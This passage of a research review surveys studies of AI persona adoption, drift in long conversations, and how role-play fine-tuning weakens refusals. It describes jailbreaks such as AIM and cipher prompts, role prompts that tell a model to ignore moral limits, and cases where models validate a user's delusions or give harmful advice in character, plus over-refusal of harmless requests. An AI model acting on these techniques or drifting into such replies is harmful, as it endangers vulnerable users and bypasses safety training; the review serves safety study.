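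That result probably isn't general, so a developer who checks only who a model says it is could miss harmful changes. Apart from three unmodified models, every combination that Berczi and colleagues tested involved an attempt to give the model a persona. Some of their measures of value drift also require the model to speak in character, so a model that rejected the identity would automatically score low on them. A model that was trained on bad medical advice and gives harmful answers under its usual name would show value drift without a change of identity, which Berczi and colleagues did not find in any of their models.

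Models also differed greatly in how readily they took on a persona. With a role prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an adoption depth of 0.35 and Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.96. Claude rarely refused the identity questions outright, and mostly answered them as an assistant. Berczi and colleagues suggest that this is due to Anthropic's character and safety training, though they could not test it. In Costa and colleagues' comparison, the same Claude model changed its moral ratings between personas about as much as other models did. A persona may therefore change how Claude answers more readily than it changes who Claude claims to be.

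### How far to trust the scores

Berczi and colleagues call Personascope a work in progress. Most combinations had only eight samples per test, although increasing this to 32 for the four Voldemorts changed the results little. The error margins don't account for variation between training runs, repeated judgements by the same judge, or prompt wordings. Berczi and colleagues also did not correct for refusals, which affect the results of cautious models such as Claude most. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave nearly the same adoption scores for the four Voldemorts and a slightly lower value drift for the prompted one (0.58 instead of 0.64).

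Wording is the biggest problem. Several early results fell sharply when Berczi and colleagues replaced leading questions with open ones, apparently because the leading questions had suggested the answers. In one test, they asked the tagged model to step out of character and describe its relationship to the persona, and looked for signs that the model saw the assistant as a subordinate. That score fell from 0.80 to 0.00. The rate at which Voldemort justified his modern knowledge in character fell from 0.94 to 0.55, and the rate at which models with tagged personas acknowledged playing a role fell from 0.95 to 0.45.

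The main results use the open questions, so these failures do not directly undermine them. But the failures are a reason to distrust any single striking statement a model makes about its own role, including those in the transcripts Berczi and colleagues published.

### A persona behind a tag

The tagged version of Voldemort tests whether markers can confine a role to the text they surround. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* describes how Berczi, Kim and colleagues built such personas. They take harmless biographical facts in question-and-answer form and put a marker at the start and end of each. They mix these with unmarked, ordinary assistant answers, such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace". The model can then learn that the markers mean it should answer as the character.

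The model fine-tuned to play Voldemort had an adoption depth of 0.59 with the markers. Berczi and colleagues describe its depth without them as near zero, but they also report a difference of about 0.40, which would put it at roughly 0.2. On either figure, the same model took on the Voldemort persona when the markers were present and mostly behaved as an assistant when they were absent, whereas the model trained without tags took on the persona everywhere.

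The earlier study provides better evidence that the markers themselves cause the separation. It put facts about Adolf Hitler in the conversation, without fine-tuning. When the researchers moved the markers to the assistant's answers, the pattern reversed, and the model took on the Hitler persona for questions without markers.

They also tried to remove a tagged Hitler persona from a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 by showing it ordinary assistant answers. The rate at which the model identified as Hitler fell from 60% to zero when those answers included the persona's markers, but rose to 72% when they did not. The model seems to have learned separate behavior for each format, so examples of its default character without the markers did not weaken the persona that appeared with them.

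Without a tag, longer training made the role harder to undo. Ordinary assistant answers in the conversation recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the Hitler facts, but only 14% after five.

These experiments support the hypothesis that practice can keep characters separate, with the same qualification as Zhao and colleagues' goblin experiment. Unlike the untagged model, the tagged model had practised its default character alongside the role, so either the tag or the extra practice could have protected that character. Finding out which would require training a model on tagged facts alone. The figures without the tag also measure only identity. A model that no longer calls itself Voldemort could still have picked up some of his manner or values, much as the assistant in the story experiment picked up an adviser's bad habit without claiming to be him.

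## Drift during a conversation

The markers in Berczi and colleagues' experiments showed a model exactly when to change character. Ordinary conversations have no such markers, yet a model's character can still change as they go on. This persona drift can move a model without an assigned role away from its default character, or return a model with an assigned role to the default. The weights stay the same in both cases.

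### Building the Assistant Axis

To follow this movement, Lu and colleagues built a measure of how close a model is to its default character at any point in a conversation. They gave three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, five prompts for each of 275 roles and asked the same 240 questions under every prompt, which produced 1,200 responses per role from each model. One question asked how the model views people who take credit for others' work, because a diplomatic character and an acerbic one should answer it differently.

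Lu and colleagues discarded the responses in which the model failed to take on the role. They then averaged the activations at a middle layer over every token of the remaining responses to get a vector for each role. If a model played a role fully in some responses and only partly in others, they made a separate vector for each group, which gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model. They computed a vector for the default character in the same way, using 1,200 answers to the same questions with no role prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

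They then ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors. This finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction that accounts for the most remaining difference, and so on. The first component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers, analysts and consultants. The roles were arranged along it in nearly the same way in every model, with a correlation above 0.92 between any two models.

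Lu and colleagues located the default character among the roles by putting each of the top ten components on a scale from 0 to 1, with the two most extreme roles at the ends. The default was only 0.03 from one end of the first component, but its position on the other nine was unremarkable, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end. They calculated the components without the default's own vector, so its extreme position on the first is a real finding about the models, although a different list of roles might have produced different components.

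The Assistant Axis itself takes only a subtraction:

a = d − r

Here d is the average activation of the default character, and r is the average of the vectors for roles that the model played fully. To place a reply on the axis, Lu and colleagues average its activations and measure how far that average lies in the direction of a. A higher value means the model is closer to its default character. The axis is similar but not identical to the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. Lu and colleagues recommend defining the axis by subtraction because the first component may not mean the same thing in every model. In the older Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not clearly separate the assistant from other characters.

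Lu and colleagues recorded the activations of the base version of Gemma 2 27B as it read the chat version's responses. The first three components closely matched the chat model's, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. Pretraining had therefore taught the network to tell these characters apart, but the base model played no roles itself, so the match doesn't show that it had an assistant of its own. In a separate test, the researchers pushed two base models towards the assistant end and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings, so the assistant seems to draw on helpful human characters already in the base models.

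One axis can't capture everything about a default character, and that character may differ between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) rebuilt the axis in about 30 languages. The Chinese axis had a cosine similarity of 0.62 to the English one, the lowest of any language with plentiful text online. The paper suggests this may be because Qwen3 models refuse or give false answers on politically sensitive topics in Chinese, which could make rule-following a larger part of the Chinese assistant's character.

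### Conversations that pull a model away

To see what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems, and philosophical questions about AI. The tested models had no system prompt. To make sure the results did not depend on one simulated user's habits, they repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user.

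All three models stayed near their default character while helping with code. They moved well away from it when the user talked about emotional problems or questioned them about their own nature, whichever system played the user. Llama drifted most in the philosophical conversations. Gemma also drifted in some writing sessions, probably because users asked for a particular author's voice.

The messages before the model's lowest positions included personal disclosures, such as a user describing how their hands shook in a pottery class, and complaints that the model was "still hedging". Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or a tighter sentence kept the model near the assistant end.

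Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just written. They turned each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used it to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. This suggests a less gradual process than Anthropic describes in its own summary of the study, which states that emotional and philosophical conversations made models "steadily drift away from the Assistant". A steady decline over 15 turns could occur simply because the user's messages become more personal.

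If so, a change of subject should bring the default character back, and in one example it did. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Its position fell, then fell further when the user asked about the broker's background. It rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After several of these, the model was back in its usual range. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated trials, though it had answered the earlier unethical questions every time. The recovery took several messages, so the latest message can't be the only one that matters.

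Distance from the default also predicts harmful replies to some extent. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to create 2,750 opening exchanges, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the opening reply was from the assistant end, the more of those requests the model tended to fulfil. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52 in size, so position explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies, but those far from it did not always do so. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from it, but the demon's replies were more harmful. Leaving the default character therefore seems to remove a safeguard, but it does not determine which character the model adopts instead.

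Those opening positions came from role prompts, so the correlation is only indirect evidence that natural drift is dangerous. The direct evidence is a few simulated conversations. In one, a user became convinced that they were awakening Qwen's consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen, which had been cautious at first, replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama became an isolated user's companion and endorsed their wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages while keeping the activations within the assistant's normal range, the replies were more careful, which suggests that drift contributed to the original replies. How often this happens to real users is unknown, and none of the three models was among the most capable even when the study came out.

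### What happens after hours of coding

Models stayed in character through 15 turns of coding, but programmers now work with AI agents for hours. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 long sessions donated by users, mostly software work. It used one of these sessions, with 1,242 user turns, to compare 23 models.

At 12 points in the session, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect later answers. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant. Drift was the average score after the filler minus the average score after the real session.

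For 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Asked for its favourite programming language, a model might say after the filler that it had no preferences, but after the real session choose Python and praise its quick feedback. The change was present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily. It usually survived when the software replaced part of the conversation with a summary to save space. Material from an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the change was not due to anything specific to this session.

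This conflicts with Lu and colleagues' result less than it seems. They measured models' activations during coding, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards. A model could stay close to its default character while fixing a bug and still talk about itself more freely when asked. The drift was also fairly mild. The main results come from five questions about coding, and 22 of the models showed less drift on a broader set of 25 questions. Having a favourite language is harmless, but some models also wrote much longer answers and ignored formatting instructions.

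A short exchange that reminded the model of its usual manner restored that manner in nearly every model tested. But Ding and colleagues' control exchanges suggest that much of the effect may have come from the interruption itself.

### How assigned characters fade

Models can also drift in the other direction, away from a role they have been given. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models playing eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Gaston, the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*. Each dialogue ran for just over 100 rounds. In half of them, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions. In the rest, the user made ordinary requests taken from real chatbot conversations, such as asking for a shortbread recipe.

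Testing a model partway through many long dialogues would normally take a lot of compute, so Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated each dialogue in advance, cut it off at ten evenly spaced points, and placed each test question after the remaining part. They also asked the models the same questions without assigning them a character, to see how they would respond by default at the same stage.

The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined as the conversations went on, and declined more when the user made ordinary requests. The models had not lost the instruction, because the role prompt was still there and every dialogue fit well within the context window. Larger models stayed in character better, though not completely.

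As the dialogues went on, the role-playing models looked increasingly like the default character. Their personality test scores moved away from the characters' scores and towards those of the same models with no role. Early on, answers given as Gaston contained words such as "magnificent", while answers given with no role contained phrases such as "As an AI". The number of word patterns that distinguished the two kinds of answer fell by 41% over the full dialogues.

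The models also became more cautious again. At first, models playing a character complied with more harmful requests than they did by default, but by the end they refused such requests at close to the default rate. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, first answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but refused it after 102 rounds. The models did not return to their default behavior in every respect, however. From the start, they refused more harmless requests in character than by default, and they refused even more after the interviews. For example, a model playing the witch Mary Sibley first answered a question about staging a massacre for a television show and later refused it.

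The character may fade because the role prompt becomes a smaller part of what the model reads. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work on this idea, including a study by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds. They suggested that the model attends less to the system prompt as the conversation grows. This could explain why a character weakens, but not why the assistant replaces it. The assistant presumably returns because post-training has made it the most likely speaker when the context doesn't strongly suggest another.

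The user's requests probably contribute too. Recipes and travel plans are the kind of practical task that kept Lu and colleagues' models near the assistant end. Asking Gaston for a shortbread recipe would then have the same effect as asking the insider trader for research tips, because both give the model a task the assistant usually does. In an interview, the user keeps prompting the character to speak, and each answer adds more of his voice for the model to continue. This would explain why interviews preserved the characters' style better, but it hasn't been tested directly. The two kinds of dialogue led to similar declines on questions about a character's own background and expertise.

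### The agent that stopped being Paul

An agent can also suddenly return to its default identity without its user noticing. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes one such incident and a series of experiments meant to explain it. In February 2026, Paul, a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, received a series of automated "heartbeat" messages prompting it to check for tasks. When its user next greeted it on the chat service Discord, it referred to Paul as somebody else and claimed that it couldn't send messages there.

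He first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had made the agent drop the persona. But the agent never dropped it in 46 tests with the persona's prompt in place, including an exact replay of the incident. The cause was a software fault. The program supplied Paul's description when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. The agent could still read its earlier conversations as Paul, but the system prompt no longer included an instruction to be him.

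Fraile Navarro then reproduced both conditions. None of the 20 sessions with Paul's description present on every turn failed, but 37 of the 40 without it did. In the failed sessions, the agent treated Paul as someone else, failed to recognise the chat channel, or answered the user with the code meant for heartbeats. A single heartbeat was enough to cause failure, and 15 heartbeats made it no more likely.

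Even without the description, a conversation could maintain the persona for a while. When the agent had just talked with a person and the conversation was full of details about Paul, it kept his identity in all 20 sessions. Unlike that conversation, the heartbeats are automated and contain almost nothing about Paul, and it is unclear from the experiment which difference matters. Putting the description back restored the persona in all 10 sessions tested.

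An agent could also seem to have recovered when it had not. In the original incident, the user objected, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the agent went back to chatting normally. The same objection brought back normal chat in 13 of the 37 failed sessions. In a larger set of tests, Fraile Navarro asked agents that had apparently recovered who was speaking. Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the description. He revised the scoring rules after the original ones proved ambiguous, but the results were nearly the same under the original rules (0 of 18 and 15 of 17).

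Fraile Navarro distinguishes a represented identity from an enacted one. The agent had plenty of information about Paul and could talk about him, but it answered as Claude. A normal-sounding reply is therefore weak evidence about which character is speaking when testing whether a model has returned to its own character.

The experiments used one model and one kind of agent software. The software had its own long system prompt, which remained when Paul's description disappeared, so the return to Claude may be due to that prompt as well as to training. This also differed from the drift in the long dialogues, where characters faded while their prompts were still present. Paul's identity was stable as long as his description was there, although the sessions were much shorter and the tests did little to measure his manner.

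### When models talk to each other

Users do a lot to keep a model in character, so it is useful to see where models end up when no user is present. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, some against copies of themselves and others against a different model. They were looking for attractors, which are states that a system settles into from many different starting points.

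Ko and Geiping converted each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so the remainder mostly reflected how the model spoke. When a model debated its own copy, its replies began in roughly the same region as other models' replies and then moved towards a region of their own. This also happened when neither side had a position to defend, and repeated runs ended in similar regions.

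Their measure of how well these regions separate is less convincing. It takes the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, then divides it by the spread of the model's own final replies. They treat any result above 1 as a sign of separation, but two models with equal spread would score 2 even if their replies overlapped completely. Four of the eight models scored below 2.

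When different models debated, Ko and Geiping calculated how far each moved towards its partner:

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

Here s_A and s_B are where the two models finish when each debates itself, and m is where model A finishes when it debates model B. An α of 0 means model A didn't move towards its partner, and 1 means it moved the whole distance. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least towards its partners, with an average α of 0.27, and they picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, but the only partner listed for it is another small OpenAI model. All the models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to their partner, so α describes only part of their movement.

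These measurements are of text, not activations, and debating style is only one part of a character. Still, they suggest that some models keep their own manner under another speaker's influence much better than others do.

A model can settle into behavior unlike that of a helpful assistant. According to Ko and Geiping, Anthropic reported in 2025 that more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 followed the same course, from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" state. Neither copy had a user's task to work on. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm, and the effect built up.

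### Why the default is both strong and weak

Models often drift from an assigned character back to their default character, which suggests that the default is stable, but a few personal messages can also move them away from it. The persona selection model offers one way to reconcile these results. If a model treats each message as evidence about who would be replying, a request for a shortbread recipe suggests an assistant, while a late-night confession suggests a close friend. The default would then be strong only in conversations that resemble the work assistants usually do.

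The default assistant's position among the roles may add to this. It lies at one end of the main component, with hardly any roles beyond it, so almost any other character a conversation suggests will pull the model in the same general direction, away from the assistant.

Neither kind of drift is evidence that practising roles erodes a model's character, because these experiments changed only the text given to models that had already been trained. Drift could have lasting effects if a company trained a model on the resulting conversations, as may have happened with ChatGPT's goblins, but the training would then be the cause of the lasting change.

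Researchers could still use drift to test for erosion. They could send a model the same emotional or probing messages before and after role-play fine-tuning, and track its position on the Assistant Axis as it receives them. They would have to rebuild the axis for each version, because fine-tuning can rotate directions inside a model, as it did with Sturgeon and colleagues' truth probes.

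## What fine-tuning on role-play does to a model

Role-play fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike the conversations in the drift experiments. Developers use it because a model trained on a character's lines usually plays that character better than one given only a description. It is also the most direct test of whether training a model to imitate others weakens its default character.

### Ninety-five characters, one model each

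Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained 95 copies of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Meta, each on a single character. The title refers to the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, whose playful tone the model used to justify harmful actions. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* is a separate study whose first author is also called Zhao.

The lines came from RoleBench, a collection of about 168,000 examples covering 100 characters. Some are general instructions answered in the character's voice, and others are questions about the character's own life. Before and after the training, the researchers gave the model 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer explicitly refused. The refusal rate fell from 98.46% to an average of 74.78%. Role-play improved at the same time, with a score for overlap with reference answers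 rising from 19.62 to 27.32.

The results varied greatly by character. Zhao and colleagues looked more closely at ten, which they had picked at random from groups they considered positive, negative or hard to classify. They give figures for four of them:

| Character | Refusal rate after training | Share of training examples flagged as risky |
|---|---|---|
| Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street* | 23.5% | 40% |
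| Gaston, the hunter in *Beauty and the Beast* | 44.7% | 41% |
| Stephen Hawking | 88.9% | 20% |
| Queen Catherine, a shrewd and compassionate ruler | 94.0% | 27% |

The last column comes from a safer training method that Zhao and colleagues also developed. They flagged an example if the original model was more likely to write it when told to play the role and ignore moral and legal limits than when told only to play the role. Gaston's flagged lines were more abrasive than his others. Hawking's flagged lines sounded less like him than his others, which suggests that sounding like Hawking was itself fairly safe.

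Counting explicit refusals is a crude way to measure safety. When asked what would happen if someone gave their mother bleach to drink, the original model explained that it could kill her, while a model trained on Gaston joked that "no one drinks like Gaston". The first answer is responsible and the second is much worse, but a judge looking only for refusals could score them the same because neither rejects the question. Some of the fall in refusals may therefore reflect a change in how models answer more than a change in how much harm their answers could do.

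In another example, the original model declined to explain how to make bullets for a homemade gun. The model trained to role-play Hawking recommended steel or a specialised material, and nothing in its answer sounded like Hawking. The training had made the model more compliant, but training on almost anything else might have done the same.

### Whether the role was switched on

Zhao and colleagues do not say, even in their appendices, whether the models had a role prompt when they received the harmful requests, which one needs to know to interpret these results. They seem to have tested the original model without a role prompt. Its refusal rate on BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests, is 91.40% both in the main comparison and in the no-prompt condition of an experiment on system prompts.

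If the fine-tuned models had no role prompt either, the training changed their default behaviour. If they had one, the comparison is between an assistant and a model playing a character, so the result does not measure the default character.

A prompt alone could have had a large effect. When Zhao and colleagues used a system prompt to tell the original model to play a role and ignore religious, moral and legal constraints, its refusal rate on BeaverTails fell to 63.30% without any training. The average after training on the ten selected roles was 69.31%. They did not measure refusals with an ordinary role prompt, so we can't tell from their data how much of the decline after training such a prompt would have caused.

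The missing detail also affects how the results fit with *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, whose findings suggest that a villain's distinctive role prompt should keep his habits away from the assistant. Yet training on Freddy Krueger produced one of the largest falls in refusals. If his role prompt was on during the test, the results don't conflict, because the model was playing him well. They may not conflict if the prompt was absent from both training and testing either, since the model would have had no cue for separating Freddy from the assistant.

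Each model also learned only one role, and Zhao and colleagues do not describe any practice at answering as the assistant, so the study does not test whether practice helps a model keep characters separate. Even if the refusal tests measured the default character, they could show at most that narrow training damages it, not what happens to a model that practises many roles.

### Three models and five jailbreaks

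Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other models, using the ten selected characters and three sets of harmful requests. They also tried five jailbreaks. The figures below are refusal rates before and after training, so a higher rate is safer.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 95.1% → 73.0% | 78.8% → 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% → 81.3% | 45.6% → 47.3% |
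| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% → 91.4% | 30.4% → 35.9% |

After role-play training, all three models refused fewer plain requests, though the drop was much smaller for Gemma than for LLaMA. Resistance to jailbreaks fell sharply in LLaMA and rose slightly in the other two models, so Zhao and colleagues' statement that it "improves notably" is wrong for LLaMA and overstated for the others.

Even those gains depend on one attack, which writes the request in a cipher. Gemma's refusals of these requests rose from 25.0% to 77.5%, and Qwen's from 0% to 20%. Without that attack, the average falls in all three models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training made the models worse at reading encoded text. If so, the higher refusal rates come from a lost skill and are not evidence of a firmer character.

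The most relevant attack is AIM, short for "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian", which tells the model to pursue goals without regard for ethics. LLaMA refused every AIM request before role-play training and 53.2% afterwards, while Qwen's refusal rate fell from 92.0% to 68.2%. Gemma had refused only 6% before training, so its rate had little room to fall. The drops in LLaMA and Qwen suggest that training made their character easier to displace under pressure. However, both models had also become more willing to answer harmful requests with no jailbreak, so the AIM results may reflect a general loss of caution.

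The damage depends on the model and the training method as well as the character. The figures above come from updating all of a model's weights. Zhao and colleagues also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. With LoRA, LLaMA's refusal rate for plain requests fell less, to 83.3%, but Gemma's fell further, to 85.7%.

### What harmless training does

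Many other kinds of training data also weaken refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded more often against two older models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, after fine-tuning on school maths problems, sentiment classification, and code. None of this data was meant to be harmful or gave the model a character to play.

One explanation is that safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. *SafeCOMM* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on telecommunications texts with base models that had never had safety training. On harmful requests, the two kinds of model differed strongly over the first few tokens and then quickly became similar. A model like this can start with "I cannot, but" and then give the answer. A little further training may be enough to change those opening words.

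*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews other explanations. Safety may depend on a small, scattered part of the network that new training easily disturbs. Models may also be "elastic", meaning that further training quickly pulls them back towards what they learned in pretraining, which used far more data. This second explanation is close to the worry that a default character is weak because developers added it late, but it would apply to fine-tuning on arithmetic as much as to fine-tuning on role-play.

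Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives, the rules that define what a model gets rewarded for, in *Objective Matters*. They used LoRA to train small open models on between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens of harmless data, which covered maths problems, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity advice. They then tested the models with five simple jailbreaks, such as asking for a Wikipedia article on a harmful topic or telling the model to role-play an unrestricted assistant.

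The table gives the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded against LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged over the different amounts of training. Here, lower is safer.

| Objective | What the model learns to do | Maths | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitate the example answers | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Inoculation prompting | Imitate them, with some prompts openly requesting bad behaviour | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
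| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Prefer a good answer to a bad one | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Imitate answers that follow a "safe" or "unsafe" marker | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) | Imitate good answers and prefer them to bad ones | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| KL-regularised fine-tuning | Imitate the examples while staying close to the original model | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

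Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the objective matters little at first but a great deal after longer training. With plain supervised fine-tuning and DPO, jailbreak success on the maths models rose steeply as training continued. With ORPO, it stayed low, at 8.7% after 800,000 tokens.

The averages only partly support this. On maths, supervised fine-tuning had the second-lowest rate of the six objectives, although Vennemeyer and colleagues describe it as one of the two most vulnerable. The average may hide a rise in the longer training runs, because it gives the shorter runs equal weight. On the other three subjects, the objectives differ by no more than 1.6 points, with error margins of nearly two points either way. The evidence that the choice of objective matters therefore comes mainly from long training runs, and it is clearest for maths.

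The researchers also tested whether the models answered personality questions as a Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic person would. In the models trained on maths, these traits became noticeably stronger after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of supervised fine-tuning, even though the training data consisted of correct solutions to school problems. The traits also rose with DPO and inoculation prompting, but not measurably with ORPO or KL-regularised training. Scores for toxicity, truthfulness and gender bias stayed largely stable, though.

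The result matters for studies of role-play, even though it is based on questionnaire answers. A researcher who trained a model to play a schemer and then found it more Machiavellian would naturally attribute the change to the role, but training on a few hundred thousand tokens of arithmetic might have had a similar effect.

The inoculation result also shows that a test of refusals can miss a change in character. According to Vennemeyer and colleagues, models trained this way resisted jailbreaks better than models trained by plain imitation, yet their dark traits increased about as much.

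### How much a control could explain

Of the six objectives, plain supervised fine-tuning is the closest to a benign control for role-play training because it uses the same basic method as Zhao and colleagues' main experiment. ORPO and DPO also used unsafe replies as examples of what the model should avoid.

By a rough calculation, further training alone might explain up to about half of the role-play effect. Role-play training lowered LLaMA's refusal rate on AdvBench by 23.7 points. After supervised fine-tuning, Vennemeyer and colleagues' models gave in to 8.5% to 12.4% of jailbreak attempts, depending on the subject. They show the original model's rate only on graphs, but it can't have been below zero, so the average increase was at most 8.5 to 12.4 points. Dividing by 23.7 gives an upper limit of 36% to 52% of the role-play effect. If the original model had given in to a hypothetical 5%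 of attempts, the share would be 15% to 31%.

The answer changes if the role-play figure comes from LoRA, the method Vennemeyer and colleagues used. With LoRA, role-play training lowered LLaMA's refusal rate on AdvBench by only 10.7 points, from 98.46% to 87.75%. The upper limit on the share of the effect that ordinary training could explain then becomes 79% to 116%, so ordinary training could account for all of it.

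Subtracting one study's result from the other's would be misleading for several more reasons. One study counted explicit refusals of plain requests, while the other used a classifier to score the success of jailbreaks. They used different versions of LLaMA. Even when both used LoRA, Zhao and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights, five times as high. Vennemeyer and colleagues' averages include very short training runs, so they probably understate the effect of a long one.

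The differences between characters are a better guide, because Zhao and colleagues trained every copy in the same way. The Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine models had refusal rates 70 points apart, which suggests that further training wasn't the only cause. Catherine's model refused almost as often as the original, so this amount of training doesn't have to do much damage.

What the character says must therefore matter, at least while the model is playing it. But this doesn't show what fine-tuning on neutral data would have done, since a model playing a dutiful queen may have more reason to refuse a criminal request than one trained on a maths textbook. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) builds on the same idea by fine-tuning a model to adopt a safety-minded role as a defence against jailbreaks.

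### Personas that become steadier

If fine-tuning on role-play made a model generally unstable, the trained persona should be unstable too. The evidence mostly suggests that it remains stable, although this evidence is weaker than it first appears.

In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) used transcripts of public meetings to train large open models to speak as real judges, school board members and councillors. The models then held simulated meetings. A classifier trained on the real speakers predicted who was talking, and the researchers compared its accuracy in the first and last tenths of each meeting. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 with prompting alone and 0.080 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned personas were steadier in 12 of 18 comparisons.

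Most of that improvement came from simulated court hearings. In four comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-2.5-72B, the prompted judges became much harder to recognise as the hearing went on, and fine-tuning largely prevented this. In the other 14 comparisons, the published figures imply that average drift rose slightly with fine-tuning, from about 0.058 to 0.072. A second measure, which checked only whether a remark could plausibly have come from the speaker, gave mixed results.

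Some of the remaining drift was also an improvement, because the fine-tuned personas often became easier to recognise over time. Merrill and Srivastava suggest this happened because the training examples included earlier dialogue. A simulated meeting starts with little earlier dialogue but soon comes to resemble the training data.

With no system prompt, the fine-tuned models still produced remarks that passed for the target speaker 29% to 34% of the time, compared with 8% to 9% for the original models. The fine-tuned models' rate was about half what it was with the full prompt. They had therefore kept some of the persona without the prompt, though they were still in a simulated meeting. The researchers did not test whether a model trained to speak as a judge would sound like one when asked for a recipe.

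Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *EduPersona*, where they trained three open models to play schoolchildren with ten different personalities, making 30 versions in all. Before training, the models' average scores for staying in character ranged from 0.68 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. After training, all three averaged about 0.84. They scored highest when playing anxious students (0.90) and lowest when playing conscientious ones (0.73).

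In a further test, the models took part in a ten-turn English lesson during which the instructions describing the student were removed. The fine-tuned version of Qwen3 stayed in character, scoring 0.92. GPT-4o, which had only been prompted to play the student, averaged 0.48 and fell below 0.50 in the later turns. Zhu and colleagues count this as a failure by GPT-4o, and for a classroom simulation it is. For someone concerned about the default character, it looks more like a successful return to that character, since GPT-4o stopped playing the student once the instructions were gone and Qwen3 did not.

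A model can therefore have a steadier trained persona and a weaker default character, and steadying the persona may even weaken the default. Neither study measured refusals or compared the trained models with copies trained on ordinary text, so they can't show whether the models had become harder to return to their assistant character.

### A narrower range of people

All of these models learned one persona at a time or a small cast. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on many literary characters. They had both it and the original model answer a personality questionnaire as each of 1,144 invented people, described by attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies.

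One of their measures is the number of answer options that the whole population effectively uses:

E = 1 / Σ_c p_c²

Here p_c is the share of the population choosing option c. E is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 5 if people divide evenly among five options. Averaged over the questionnaire, E was 3.69 for a sample of real people and 3.36 for the original Llama, but only 1.36 for CoSER-Llama. About 84% of CoSER-Llama's answers were "3", the middle of the scale.

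Xiao and colleagues also checked how much of the range of human answers the simulated people covered. They drew a small region around each real person's set of answers and measured the share of regions that contained at least one simulated person. That share fell from 47% with the original Llama to 16% with CoSER-Llama. The simulated people's answers also reflected their assigned personalities less clearly, with the correlation falling from 0.92 to 0.80. The range of answers from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, also narrowed after similar training, but by less.

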